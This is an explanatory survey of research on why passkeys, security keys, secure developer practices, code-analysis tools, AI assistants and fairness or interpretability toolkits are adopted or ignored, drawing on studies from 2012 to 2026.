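HTTPS does not help someone who types a password into a phisher's site. One remedy is a login that gives the user nothing useful to reveal. A security key is a small device that connects to a computer by plug or wirelessly and authenticates the user by signing a message with a private key. A passkey is a credential that uses the same kind of cryptography and is usually stored on a phone or computer.

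### Why passwords survived

Inventors had been proposing replacements for passwords for decades. In *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2012) rated 35 of them against 25 benefits. Eight of the benefits concern usability, such as having nothing to carry; six concern deployability, such as working with existing browsers and costing almost nothing per user; and 11 concern security. A scheme could offer a benefit fully, partially or not at all. The table compares passwords with logging in using only a code that the website texts to the user.

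| Benefits | Passwords | Texted code |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (8) | 4 full, 1 partial | 3 full, 3 partial |
| Deployability (6) | 6 full | 3 full, 1 partial |
| Security (11) | 4 full, 1 partial | 8 full, 2 partial |

Bonneau and colleagues refused to total the scores, because some benefits matter more than others and their importance depends on the account. They suggested that anyone who wants a ranking should weight each rating before adding. If a full benefit counts as 1 and a partial one as a half, texted codes score 17 and passwords 15 with equal weights. If a small website triples the weight of each deployability benefit, passwords lead 27 to 24.

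None of the 35 schemes kept all the benefits of passwords, and all scored worse than passwords on deployability. A handheld reader for bank cards got full marks for security, but no scheme got full marks for usability. A website that gave up passwords would therefore exchange one set of drawbacks for another and pay for the change. Bonneau and colleagues noted that employers and governments can impose a less convenient login, while websites that compete for visitors are reluctant to try.

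The comparison favoured passwords to some extent, since four of the six deployability benefits were defined by what passwords already do. Bonneau and colleagues acknowledged this but replied that the web favours passwords just as much. They also disclosed that they had helped to design four of the schemes. One was Pico, which Frank Stajano designed in 2011. Gardner (2026), writing for Cambridge's computer science department when the paper won an award, describes Pico as a trusted personal device holding a separate key pair for each account. Pico was therefore close to a passkey, but it lacked support from the companies that make phones and browsers.

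### How a security key logs someone in

Google helped to develop security keys, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, standardised them as Universal Second Factor (U2F). The Alliance and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, later developed U2F into FIDO2, according to *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* (2020). WebAuthn is the part of FIDO2 that lets a web page ask the browser for a login. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues (2016), in *Security Keys*, describe the original design. A user registers the key once with each website:

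1. The website sends the browser a challenge, which is a random value.
2. The browser passes a scrambled form of the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The key makes a new key pair for that address. It returns the public key and a "handle", which it will need later to find the private key.
4. The website stores the public key and the handle with the user's account.

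At each login, the user enters a password and then the key does its part:

1. The website sends the handle and a new challenge.
2. The browser again adds the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The key checks that it made this handle for this address. If not, it refuses.
4. The user touches the key, which signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key it stored.

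A passkey login works in much the same way, except that the user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN and needs no password.

Because the security key makes a different key pair for every site, two websites can't compare public keys to find out that they share a user. A cheap chip has little room for private keys, so Google's version encrypts each one and gives it to the website to store as the handle. Only the device that made the handle can decrypt it, and the device never runs out of space for keys. Each signature also includes a counter that goes up every time. If a website receives a lower count than before, someone may have cloned the device.

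### A phishing attempt against a code and against a key

Suppose Alice banks at bank.example, and a thief's email takes her to bamk.example, an exact copy. She doesn't notice the difference.

When Alice types her password into the fake page, the thief's software immediately enters it at the real bank. If the bank uses texted codes, it then sends her one. She types that into the fake page too, and the software uses it to log the thief in. Bonneau and colleagues had rated texted codes as resistant to phishing, but their definition covered only thieves who collect credentials for later use. Lang and colleagues withdrew the rating because attackers had begun relaying codes in real time.

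If Alice uses a security key, the thief's software can still fetch the handle and the challenge from the bank and send them to her browser. But the browser also gives the key the address it is connected to, bamk.example. The key made the handle for bank.example, so it won't sign, even if Alice touches it repeatedly. The thief can't change the address, because it comes from the browser and not the web page. The fake site could request a new key pair from the key, but the bank has no record of the new public key and would reject its signatures. The thief has Alice's password but can't log in with it alone.

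Google's Mark Risher, quoted in *On Security Tokens*, explains that the site has to prove its identity to the security key, to "take the onus off of the user". Browser padlocks and phishing toolbars had relied on users to check a site's identity, and most people failed that check in laboratory studies.

The protection doesn't stop malicious software on Alice's computer from misusing her account while she is logged in. And if the bank accepts texted codes from customers who have lost their keys, an attacker can use the fake page to tell Alice that her key isn't working and ask for a code.

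### Security keys at Google

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, who had previously logged in with one-time codes, mostly generated by a USB device. Lang and colleagues, all at Google, found that employees logged in faster with the new keys. Most employees had a tiny key that stayed in the USB port, so they only had to touch it. About 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none with security keys did. Requests for help rose slightly while Google was handing out the keys and then fell, and codes led to more requests than keys throughout. The support department estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Hardware cost more than before because each employee got about two keys.

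Lang and colleagues did not assign people to keys or codes at random, and the login times came from only two days, so the times may mostly reflect practised people who log in often. The differences are still plausible, since touching a device is quicker than copying six digits. The researchers could not measure the gain in security, because that would mean counting attacks that did not happen.

In 2018 Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that phishers had not taken over any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring keys. The spokesperson said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", so some may have gone undiscovered. Google did not say how many accounts were taken over before 2017, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Google also had a commercial interest in keys, and two days after the article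 it announced that it would sell one based on those its staff used (Vanian, 2018, *Google to Sell Titan Security Key to Fight Phishing Attacks*).

Google required its employees to use the keys, as Bonneau and colleagues would have predicted. It could also buy the hardware, staff a help desk and change its own login pages, which few other employers can do.

### Extra checks on suspicious logins

Most of Google's customers had no security key, so Google asked them for further proof of identity when a login looked suspicious. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied how these checks performed in more than 350,000 attempts to break into accounts and 1.2 million login attempts by legitimate users. Five of the seven researchers worked at Google. The last column of the table covers people on a familiar device or network.

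| Check | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Legitimate users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| Enter a texted code | 96% | 76% | 45% |
| Give the account's phone number | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Name the last login location | 10% | Too few cases | 62% |

The login checks that stopped the most attackers also stopped the most legitimate users. The measured pass rates probably understate how many legitimate users could pass, because the experiment let people skip the check after five seconds. Over 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time. But Google's summary of the research, *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019), reports that 38% of users in one experiment did not have their phone with them when asked for it. Google cited this kind of friction as its reason for not running the checks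 at every login.

Doerfler and colleagues suggest that tapping "Yes" worked better than texted codes because the phone also shows the login's location and device type. A texted code lacks that information and may stay valid for hours or days.

Security keys stopped every phishing attempt in the data, but the margin of error of 28 percentage points implies that there were only about a dozen attempts. If keys stopped 12 out of 12, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. Keys also stopped both of the targeted attacks they faced. These numbers alone would be weak evidence. A much stronger reason to trust keys is that they check the site's address, and this check works the same way however convincing the fake site is.

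Legitimate users who had turned on two-step login passed 67% of the checks that asked for a security key and 82% of those that asked for a texted code. Nearly everyone who tried the key succeeded, so the failures came from people who skipped the check or gave up, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them.

### Trouble with setup and fear of loss

People outside Google had to set up security keys without a help desk. Reynolds, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *A Tale of Two Studies*, asked 31 people to set up a YubiKey, a popular security key made by Yubico, on Google, Facebook and Windows 10. Seamons, one of the researchers, reports in a summary, *Yubikey Usability Study*, that most participants succeeded with Google, which guided them through the steps. Fewer than half succeeded with Facebook, and the same was true of Windows. Some locked themselves out of the computer, and others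 wrongly believed they had turned the protection on. In a second study, 25 people used a YubiKey in their daily lives for four weeks and generally liked it. The main obstacle for these users was therefore the setup, which each website designed in its own way.

In *Why Johnny Doesn't Use Two Factor* (2018), Das, Dingman and Camp watched students set up a Yubico security key on a Google account and recommended changes, some of which Yubico made. When they repeated the test, setup was easier, but participants were not necessarily more willing to use the key. Camp's *Why Don't People Use Two Factor?* (2018) gives the remaining reasons: people feared losing access to their accounts, saw no benefit and still had to enter a password. These findings are unusually direct evidence that improving usability may not be enough to get people to adopt a protection.

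Removing the password dealt with only one of these complaints. *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* tested keys as a complete replacement for passwords. According to Wuersching, Putz and colleagues (2023), its participants preferred the keys to passwords, but many worried about carrying them around and losing them. In *You still use the password after all* (2020), eight employees of a small software company tried keys for four weeks. They also worried about losing the keys, found that logging in took longer, and mostly thought the extra security unnecessary. Google's staff had become faster with keys, but they had switched from one-time codes, whereas a key adds a step for someone whose browser already fills in a password.

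### Synchronised passkeys

In 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft announced plans to support passkeys across their devices and browsers. With a synchronised passkey, the user does not need to buy or carry a separate device. When the user registers with a website, the phone creates a key pair, encrypts the private key, and copies it to the user's other devices through an Apple or Google account or a password manager. If the user loses the phone, the passkey is still on those other devices. The user unlocks the passkey in the same way as the phone.

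The address check still works, so a synchronised passkey resists phishing as well as a security key does. A thief who breaks into the website's database finds only public keys, which can't be used to log in. But the private key never leaves a security key in a usable form, whereas synchronisation copies it to other devices. Because these copies are legitimate, the counter meant to detect clones doesn't help.

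Synchronised passkeys also make the user depend on the company that stores them. An attacker who takes over the user's Apple or Google account and gets past the protection on its stored keys may gain access to every website those keys open. Bonneau and colleagues had raised the same concern about password managers. They marked down LastPass for requiring trust in a third party, partly because it had detected a possible theft of its encrypted passwords in 2011.

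This is probably a good tradeoff for most people. Their main risks are phishing and reused passwords, and they would not have bought a security key. People targeted by skilled attackers, such as journalists or system administrators, have more reason to carry a separate key and keep a spare.

### Recovery and changing providers

A forgotten password is usually easy to replace, because the website can send a reset link. A person who loses their only security key, or every device that holds a passkey, has to prove their identity another way, which an attacker can also try. Doerfler and colleagues found that only 22% of people recovering a Google account got past a security question, such as a mother's maiden name, and about 7% succeeded with a printed backup code, though the sample for backup codes was small. Security questions also offer little protection. Bonneau and colleagues cite an experiment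 in which 17% of acquaintances whom the account holder would not have trusted with a password guessed the answer within five tries.

Google allowed some of its weakest recovery checks, such as asking when the user opened the account, only if two-step login was off. This stopped attackers from using those checks to get into accounts with two-step login, but it also left the most careful users with fewer ways to recover their own accounts.

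Synchronisation makes it less likely that someone loses every copy of a passkey, but it makes recovery depend on the company that stores the copies. Nobody can restore the passkeys of a user who has lost every device and recovery code if the company can't read them. If its staff can restore them, an impostor may be able to persuade the staff to do so.

Moving passkeys to another provider is also harder than moving passwords, which anyone can read off one screen and type into another. Bonneau and colleagues cite a study in which people had an average of 25 online accounts. Without a way to transfer passkeys, someone with a passkey for each account would have to log in to every website and make a new one. The FIDO Alliance published draft rules for secure transfers in October 2024. A common format helps only if both providers support it, and a provider has little commercial reason to make leaving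 easy.

### Availability and use in late 2026

Dashlane, which sells a password manager that also stores passkeys, publishes some of the few figures on how much people use them. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Dashlane customers made about 2.5 million passkey logins a month in 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. The share of customers with at least one passkey rose from 40% to 57%. But customers still used passkeys for fewer than half of their logins on the large websites that accept them.

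| Website | Logins with a passkey |
|---|---|
| Google | 28% |
| PayPal | 18% |
| Amazon | 17% |
| eBay | 8% |

Dashlane (2026) called this an "adoption gap". Its data cover only the logins that its software handles, so they miss passkeys that the same people keep with Apple or Google. But people who install a password manager probably care more about security than most. These biases work in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is larger. Dashlane would also benefit if websites followed its recommendation to push users towards passkeys.

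On 4 December 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that more than 120 companies and services in Japan offered passkeys, over twice as many as a year before, according to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch (2026). This figure measures availability, so a company is counted once it adds passkeys to its login page, even if hardly any of its customers use them. The Alliance exists to promote the technology, and many of its members sell it.

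Knowing about passkeys doesn't lead people to use them at work either. Yubico and Okta, which both sell phishing-resistant logins, surveyed 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reports that 87% were familiar with passkeys, yet 43% logged in to their work accounts with a username and password, the most common answer. About half had received a username and password when they started their current job. The companies conclude that people keep using whatever the IT department gives them on the first day, and that new employees should get phishing-resistant logins instead of passwords. The survey doesn't show that the first day is decisive, because an employer that issues passwords to new staff may not offer anything else later.

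Survey respondents also saw two emails about a staff handbook, one written by a person and one by AI, and only 36% identified the human one. Pogorelec takes this as a reason to let a key check the website instead of relying on people to read carefully. The conclusion is sound, but the test supports it only weakly, because recognising AI writing is a different skill from recognising fraud.

### Why companies hold back

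Companies that might replace passwords face many of the obstacles that Bonneau and colleagues described. Lassak, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?*, interviewed 28 people, including security chiefs, managers of login systems and FIDO2 experts. The barriers they found included account recovery, extra friction for users, technical problems, regulation and firms' security culture. Interviews can't measure how much each barrier matters.

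Most websites offer passkeys as an option alongside passwords, so users have to decide to switch. Dashlane's product chief, Christophe Frenet, wants more websites to make passkeys the default or require them. When Google automatically enrolled people in two-step login, it mostly used phones they already had and left their passwords in place. Requiring passkeys is riskier than that because some customers share devices, own old ones or will lose the only one they have.

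LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, has given its users until spring 2027 to move to passkeys. It will still need a way to let people back into their accounts if they lose their passkeys. If it does this by texting them a code, a phisher can ask for the code instead.

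## Programmers and security staff as users of security tools, 2012 to 2026

A programmer who stores a website's passwords unprotected puts every customer's account at risk, not just the one account that a customer's weak password would. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* that researchers had studied users' trouble with passwords at length, but that developers had trouble with them too.

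Programmers know far more about computers than the novices who tried PGP in 1999, but most are not security specialists, and security is rarely their assigned task. A programmer at an online shop has to get payments working, and they will work even over an insecure connection. Website administrators had similar trouble with HTTPS, but browsers warned visitors about some of their mistakes. An app that skips a security check usually works normally and shows no warning.

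### Apps that skipped the certificate check

A phone app that connects to a bank has to check the bank's certificate, just as a browser does. Its programmers seldom write that check themselves. They call a library of ready-made code through its programming interface, which is the set of commands and settings it offers.

In 2012 Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested whether programs other than web browsers checked a server's certificate correctly. They set up a server that posed as the real one and presented three certificates that a correct program would reject. One was self-signed with the right name, one was self-signed with a wrong name, and one was valid but belonged to an unrelated domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. The programs that accepted at least one of them included Chase's Android banking app and the software that Amazon and PayPal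 gave online shops for sending payment details.

Most of the libraries worked correctly. Georgiev and colleagues blamed the libraries' interfaces. An example is a setting in cURL, a popular library for fetching data from servers, that controlled whether cURL compared the name on the certificate with the server's name.

| Value | What cURL checked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the name |
| 1 | That the certificate contained a name |
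| 2 (default) | That the name matched the server |

A similar-looking setting next to it took only "true" or "false". Amazon's programmers set both to "true", which cURL read as 1 for the name check. Anyone with a valid certificate for their own domain could then pose as Amazon's payment server. The name check would have worked if the programmers had left its setting alone. PayPal's older code had switched off both checks, and the version released in April 2012 to fix this set both to "true".

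Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad", and Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, passed this criticism on to the project's mailing list (Stenberg, 2012). According to curl's documentation, version 7.28.1 rejected the value 1 and left the setting unchanged, and since version 7.66.0 the library has treated 1 the same as 2. Programs that used an updated library therefore got the name check even if nobody had corrected the "true" in their code.

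Documentation alone did not prevent such mistakes. A bright pink box in Python's manual warned that one of the language's standard modules did not check certificates, but programmers used that module and similar ones even in high-security applications. Some programmers turned the check off, sometimes only for testing, and shipped the program that way. Georgiev and colleagues chose which programs to examine, so their results show which mistakes can occur but not how common they are.

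In the same year, Fahl and colleagues analysed 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 8% contained certificate-checking code that could let an attacker in. Jon Oberheide, a security researcher, objected in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations* that an app may contain such code and never run it, for example because it belongs to a test mode. The 8% may therefore include apps that were not vulnerable. But Fahl and colleagues also attacked 100 selected apps by hand and succeeded with 41, so the problem was not confined to unused code.

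### Safer defaults on Android

Google responded by changing Android. From 2016, programmers could adjust certificate checks in a settings file without writing code. From 2018, apps built for the new version of Android used HTTPS unless the programmer chose otherwise. Google also announced that its app store would block apps with unsafe checks.

Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 1,335,322 free apps. Of the 99,212 with their own settings file, 88.87% had weaker security than the default. Even Google's Gmail app shipped with an insecure setting in 2019.

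The 88.87% figure covers only apps with a settings file, about 7% of the total, so it doesn't measure how well the defaults worked across all apps. Programmers mostly write a settings file when the default prevents something their app needs to do, and use of the file rose sharply after Android began blocking unencrypted connections. The remaining 93% of apps kept the defaults of the Android version they were built for, which is a good result for a default.

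A programmer's own code could still override the safe settings. Oltrogge and colleagues found vulnerable certificate-checking code in 5,511 of 15,000 recently published apps, or 37%. They also tried to publish vulnerable apps, and Google's store stopped only the most obvious ones. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) traced many faults to other companies' code that programmers had built into their apps. Some of this code switched off certificate checking for the whole app.

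### A test of five cryptographic libraries

In 2016 Matthew Green and Matthew Smith published ten principles for the interfaces of cryptographic libraries in *Developers Are Not the Enemy!*, named after Adams and Sasse's paper on password users. They wanted encryption built into ordinary programming interfaces, so that most programmers would never have to handle it. They also wanted safe defaults and a visible error when a library was used incorrectly, which cURL's name check had not produced. A library should have a test mode, so that nobody needs to disable the real check during development, and programmers should be able to use the library without reading its documentation.

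These principles came from experience and from studies of faulty code. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on how much a library's design matters. The researchers emailed Python programmers who had published code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and 256 took part. Each used one of five libraries, three of them advertised as easy to use, for short tasks such as making a key and encrypting data. To show that security mattered, the researchers told participants to imagine an app for volunteers who collect evidence of pollution or child labour in dangerous places and might have their devices seized.

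Simple libraries led to somewhat more secure code, because programmers can't choose a weak setting if the library doesn't offer one. But simplicity did not reliably help people write code that worked. Good documentation mattered more, especially working examples that people could find. Participants rated PyCrypto, a complex library with fairly good documentation, as more usable than Keyczar, a simple one with poor documentation. Some of the simple libraries also lacked features that the tasks required, such as a safe way to store a key, so people had to improvise.

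In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the participant wrongly thought it was secure. A background in security made people's code significantly more secure, but more experience with Python did not.

Participants in the experiment dropped out at very different rates depending on the library they were assigned. Acar and colleagues assigned more new participants to the libraries that people were abandoning, which evened out the group sizes. But those who persisted with a difficult library may have been more skilled or patient than average, so the results probably make the difficult libraries look better than they are.

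The results support Green and Smith's case for safe defaults, but suggest that their hope of doing without documentation was optimistic. Programmers copy examples, so the example in the manual effectively serves as a default.

### Storing passwords when nobody mentions security

Acar and colleagues' participants knew they were supposed to protect something. Naiakshina and colleagues tested what programmers do when nobody tells them.

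A website should store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The website should also mix in a salt, a random value that is different for each user, before hashing, so that an attacker can't look up everyone's password in one precomputed table.

In the 2017 study, 20 computer science students wrote the registration feature for a university social network. Half of them were told to store the passwords securely. The other half were told only that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces, and all of them stored the passwords as plain text. A follow-up, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the sample to 40. Only 2 of the 20 students without the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who had it. Everyone who copied code from elsewhere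 handed in a secure solution. Other researchers have found that copying spreads insecure code, so the result depends on what people copy.

Students might not behave like professionals, and some said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a company. So Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) hired freelance programmers online for a similar task in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. The freelancers, too, were significantly less likely to store passwords securely if nobody asked them to. The offer in the paper's title makes secure storage optional, but few clients would know to ask for it.

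A one-sentence instruction takes very little effort to give, and it had a larger effect than most of the warnings and lessons that researchers have tried on ordinary users, but somebody has to think of it for every task. A programming framework that hashes passwords automatically would protect the customers of clients who don't think to give the instruction.

### Code analysis at Google and Facebook

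Large companies can also use static analysis tools to check code after someone has written it. These tools read a program without running it and list likely mistakes. Most are ordinary errors that might crash the program, but some are security holes. Google and Facebook both had tools that found real bugs, but at first had trouble getting programmers to fix them.

Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described Google's experience in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, published in 2018. In 2006 Google began running a tool called FindBugs every night and listing the results on a separate web page, which programmers hardly used. During a week-long campaign in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%.

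Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the product. This put the warnings where programmers were already working, but too many were false alarms. Programmers lost confidence in the tool, and Google dropped this arrangement in 2011.

Google's next system, Tricorder, also posted comments in code review, but at most 10% of an analyser's warnings could be "effective false positives". A warning counted as one if the programmer took no useful action after seeing it, even if the warning was technically correct. Programmers could click "Not useful" on any comment, and the Tricorder team could switch off an analyser that got too many of these clicks. Many warnings came with a suggested correction that the programmer could apply with a click. By 2018 programmers were applying about 3,000 of these corrections a day and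 clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day.

Facebook had a similar experience, with clearer before-and-after figures. Dino Distefano and three colleagues reported in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) that the company first ran its static analysis tool, Infer, overnight and assigned the bugs it found to programmers. Programmers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. When Infer instead commented on each change during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

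| Company | Results in a separate list | Results in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% of reviewed warnings fixed in 2009 | No comparable rate; no more than 10% of warnings ignored or unhelpful |
| Facebook | Close to 0% fixed | Over 70% fixed |

Distefano and colleagues explain that a programmer whose change is under review still has the code in mind and is obviously the right person to fix it. Someone who receives a bug report months later has to stop other work and relearn the code.

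Facebook did not run a randomised experiment, and the near-zero figure rests on only 20 to 30 assigned bugs. The two lists also contained different kinds of bug, since a mistake that has been in a product for years without causing trouble is probably less serious than a new one. Google found signs of this when it surveyed programmers, who thought 74% of the problems flagged as they compiled new code were real, compared with 21% of those found in existing code. Timing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a jump from almost nothing to 70% is too large to dismiss.

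Google's failed attempt before 2011 shows that putting warnings in code review isn't enough if many of them are wrong. Browser users had learned to ignore certificate warnings for the same reason. Google and Facebook could act on this because they controlled the code review tool all their programmers used.

### AI coding assistants

Programmers now ask AI assistants to write much of their code, so whether anyone thinks of security depends partly on what they ask for. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password experiment with 21 students and 80 freelancers. They told some participants to use AI, some to store the passwords securely, some both and some neither.

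Many participants used AI without being told to, and they often neglected security unless the instructions mentioned it. Telling freelancers to store passwords securely still significantly raised the security of their code, and those told both to use AI and to consider security did better than people who used no AI. The students took part in 2023, and newer assistants may behave differently.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt (the number is 12 in another passage of the paper), although they had just discussed it. Only two caught a security problem that was not pointed out in the task.

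One of those two noticed that the AI's code for updating a profile accepted whatever user ID came with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack he had not considered. Years of experience did not predict who would notice problems.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI shifts programmers' thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. Their interviews are consistent with this, but the study had no comparison group coding without AI, and the earlier password studies found that programmers neglected security long before they had these tools. The participants also knew that nobody would use the code, and one said he would not have accepted it at work. Programmers can now get working code without making any of the decisions that might bring a security problem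 to mind, and this does seem new.

### Building a tool inside a security operations centre

Security staff are specialists, but they too ignore tools that don't suit their work. In a security operations centre, analysts decide which automatic alerts are real attacks. Most alerts are harmless, but to check each one, analysts must copy details between several systems and write a report.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months in such a centre at a large American university. Two doctoral students on the team trained as analysts and worked regular shifts while building an AI assistant that gathered the evidence on an alert and drafted the report. The assistant could look things up but not change anything, and an analyst still made the decision. For the last four months, the students offered it to experienced colleagues as an optional tool.

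For the first four weeks, hardly any analysts used the assistant, because it reported its findings as text that the language model might have made up. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which removed any benefit. The researchers had noticed that analysts always put screenshots in their own reports, so they had separate software capture the page behind each search and attach a screenshot, which the model could not invent.

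Use of the assistant then began to rise. In the last four weeks measured, analysts used it for 47.9% of the centre's alerts. They could also rewrite its standing instructions to suit their habits. The median text similarity between drafts and final reports was 98.2% when analysts used their own instructions, compared with 69.8% when they used the original ones.

The screenshots are a clear case of follow-on work, since the assistant's investigation stayed the same and only its presentation changed. But the study had no control group, and only three alerts had gone through the assistant before the change. Analysts were also getting used to the assistant, and the report layout changed in July. Three people handled 100 of the 108 alerts studied in detail, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

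Analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%, so high use does not show that the assistant was right, either. Analysts often had information that it lacked. For example, it could not reach a verdict on a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. In one case it invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from.

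Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, report a similar change from scepticism to regular use after two researchers spent six months with the security team of a multinational company. This support is only partly independent, because the two studies share two authors. The method is also labour-intensive, since each site needed two researchers for months, and Banstola and colleagues leave open how easily a tool built around one centre's routines could be adapted for another.

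## Practitioners and toolkits for fairness and interpretability, 2019 to 2026

Data scientists have tools for finding faults in the machine-learning models they build. Fairness toolkits help them check whether a model works worse for some groups of people than for others, and interpretability tools help them see how it reaches its predictions. By 2018 researchers had published many methods of both kinds and were packaging them as free software. Within a few years, other researchers were observing data scientists as they tried to use this software.

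### What the tools compute

Fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 compare a model's results for different groups. Suppose a lender has a model that predicts who will repay a loan. The lender tests it on 200 past borrowers from each of two groups. In each group, half of the borrowers repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 90 | 70 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 10 | 30 |
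| Defaulted, model approves | 30 | 10 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 70 | 90 |

The model is correct for 80% of the people in each group, so its accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. But it would refuse 10% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 30% of those in group B. A fairness toolkit calculates this 20-point gap and offers ways to reduce it. These change the training data, the training process or the final decisions, for example by lowering the score that people in group B need for a loan.

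SHAP and LIME, two popular tools, explain individual predictions. Suppose a model gives the average person a 25% chance of having a high income and gives one woman 70%. SHAP divides the 45-point difference among the facts about her, perhaps 20 points for her education, 15 for her age and 10 for her working hours. It adds the facts to the prediction one at a time and averages each one's effect over all possible orders. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. Both tools describe how the model used the data but don't check whether the data are correct.

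### What product teams said they needed

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. Most fairness research at the time took the training data as given and tried to correct the model, but most of the interviewees' teams thought the data mattered more. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

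Most methods for measuring unfairness also required data on each person's race or sex, which many teams did not have. School policies and privacy law typically prevent companies from collecting such details about American pupils. A team working on automated hiring built a tool, the "SETHtimator", to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable.

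Interviewees often described their teams as proactive about security risks but reactive about fairness. They typically learned of serious problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Few teams had ways to measure fairness. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated tests. The survey showed these questions to only 26% of respondents, so the percentages are based on about 69 people.

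Some remedies lay outside the model. One team's image-captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", a fix that a toolkit for adjusting predictions would not have provided.

Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity, and they acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. The average team probably did less about fairness. Even in the broader survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

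### Misreading the explanations

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find errors in their data and models. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company worked with a model that predicted income from 1994 US census records. Each used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature (such as age or education) so that people can plot and read each effect directly.

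The researchers had deliberately replaced the ages of a tenth of the people earning more than $50,000 with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at exactly 38, and the plots showed this. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six common problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

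The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They showed about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use. No more than 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the plots meant. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were more cautious about deployment.

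The survey may exaggerate how careless data scientists are at work, because nobody was going to deploy the model. The researchers also discarded 56 of 253 responses, for reasons such as gibberish answers, and some of the remaining respondents may not have tried very hard. But the closely observed sessions also showed people trusting a plot they did not understand, and some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

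Survey respondents read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP plots, which suggests that the choice of tool matters. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops the additive-model software they tested, though they had registered the comparison in advance.

Even someone who reads a SHAP plot correctly needs to know whether SHAP suits the model. SHAP gives each feature one number, which can hide effects that depend on several features together. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes training an additive model on the same data as a check. If the additive model is as accurate as the complex one, SHAP's explanations are generally trustworthy, but if it is much less accurate, readers need to treat them with caution. For practical image and language tasks, the gap in accuracy is currently very large.

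### Choosing a fairness metric

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) used focus groups, interviews and a survey to compare the toolkits with what practitioners needed. They found that the toolkits had compatibility problems, integrated poorly with other software and lacked adequate documentation. The toolkits were also hard to learn, and practitioners had little guidance on which one to adopt. The number of tools was growing as well, and *Fairness Testing* (2022) listed 41 open-source tools for testing fairness alone.

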